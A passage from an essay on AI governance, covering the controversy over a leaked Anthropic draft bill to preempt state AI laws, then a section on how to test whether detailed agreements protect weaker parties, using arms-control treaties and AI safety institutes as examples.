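Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an early version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill had already proposed overriding state laws for three years. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security,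 containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

Hashim thinks the draft was written by a company that a capricious executive had targeted. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the government. But the same judge would protect a reckless developer just as well.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within four days of the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that some members would not pass a law that left the states unconstrained. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He argued that a power as substantial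 as blocking needs a safeguard against abuse, and compared it with emergency orders on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He would let the government block first and argue in court afterwards.

The draft was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On 7 December Amodei conceded that the clauses overriding state laws had been too broad, and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill. According to a translation of his post on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), he now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed.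 He also promised to support mandatory tests and audits, as well as powers to delay or stop the release of a dangerous model. He denied that Anthropic had ever given up on strict regulation.

Anthropic and its critics share the goal of avoiding catastrophe, but this did not help them agree on who may block a model. A few days of criticism from people with much less money moved one of the world's leading AI companies, which is evidence that the strong do not always prevail, at least over wording. The critics could respond to the draft only because someone leaked it. A rule requiring companies to publish the legislative text they give to lawmakers would have made the draft public without depending on luck.

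### A fairer comparison

The outcome in each of these cases has too many possible causes. A better test would compare agreements that are alike except in how much they settled in advance.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 spells out more than the NPT does. It has one rule for all its members, deadlines for destroying stockpiles, and inspectors. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks, both missed their deadlines, but Russia declared that it had finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. No nuclear power has done anything comparable under Article VI of the NPT. This contrast is weak evidence that a more detailed treaty can bind powerful states, because generals valued chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985. The United States might have destroyed it under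 a vaguer treaty too.

Researchers would therefore need to study many agreements. For each, they could record whether the text specified who would decide the remaining questions, how unequal the parties were when they signed, and how the weaker parties had fared ten years later. They would have to account for the inequality, because strong parties are more likely to accept a fair procedure when the other parties are nearly as strong.

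Suppose that weaker parties do well in 75% of agreements between near-equals and 25% of agreements between unequals, whether or not there is a procedure. Suppose also that 16 of 20 agreements with a procedure are between near-equals, compared with four of 20 without one. Weaker parties would then do well in 13 of the agreements with a procedure (12 between near-equals and one between unequals) and seven of those without (three between near-equals and four between unequals). Someone comparing only the totals could conclude that procedures nearly double weaker parties' chances, but the whole difference arises because agreements with procedures are more often between near-equals.

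Two kinds of evidence would get around this. The first is agreements after which the balance of power changed. If the weaker parties' share moved with the balance, the text had little effect. If it stayed where the text put it, as China's votes at the Fund largely have, the text had an effect of its own. The second is the negotiators' archives. The clearest sign that the weaker parties lost something by a thin agreement would be a clause that the strong were privately ready to accept but the weak never demanded. The records of 1995 would be a good place to look, since they might show whether Washington and Moscow would have settled for renewing the NPT every 25 years.

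AI safety institutes could provide a smaller test within a few years. Britain's took its remit from ministers, while South Korea's has a basis in statute. Researchers could record each institute's remit now and check which subjects have been dropped once elections have changed some of the governments. If the institutes with statutory remits kept more of their subjects, that would be evidence for settling such questions in advance. The evidence would be stronger if the new governments had campaigned against the subjects that survived.
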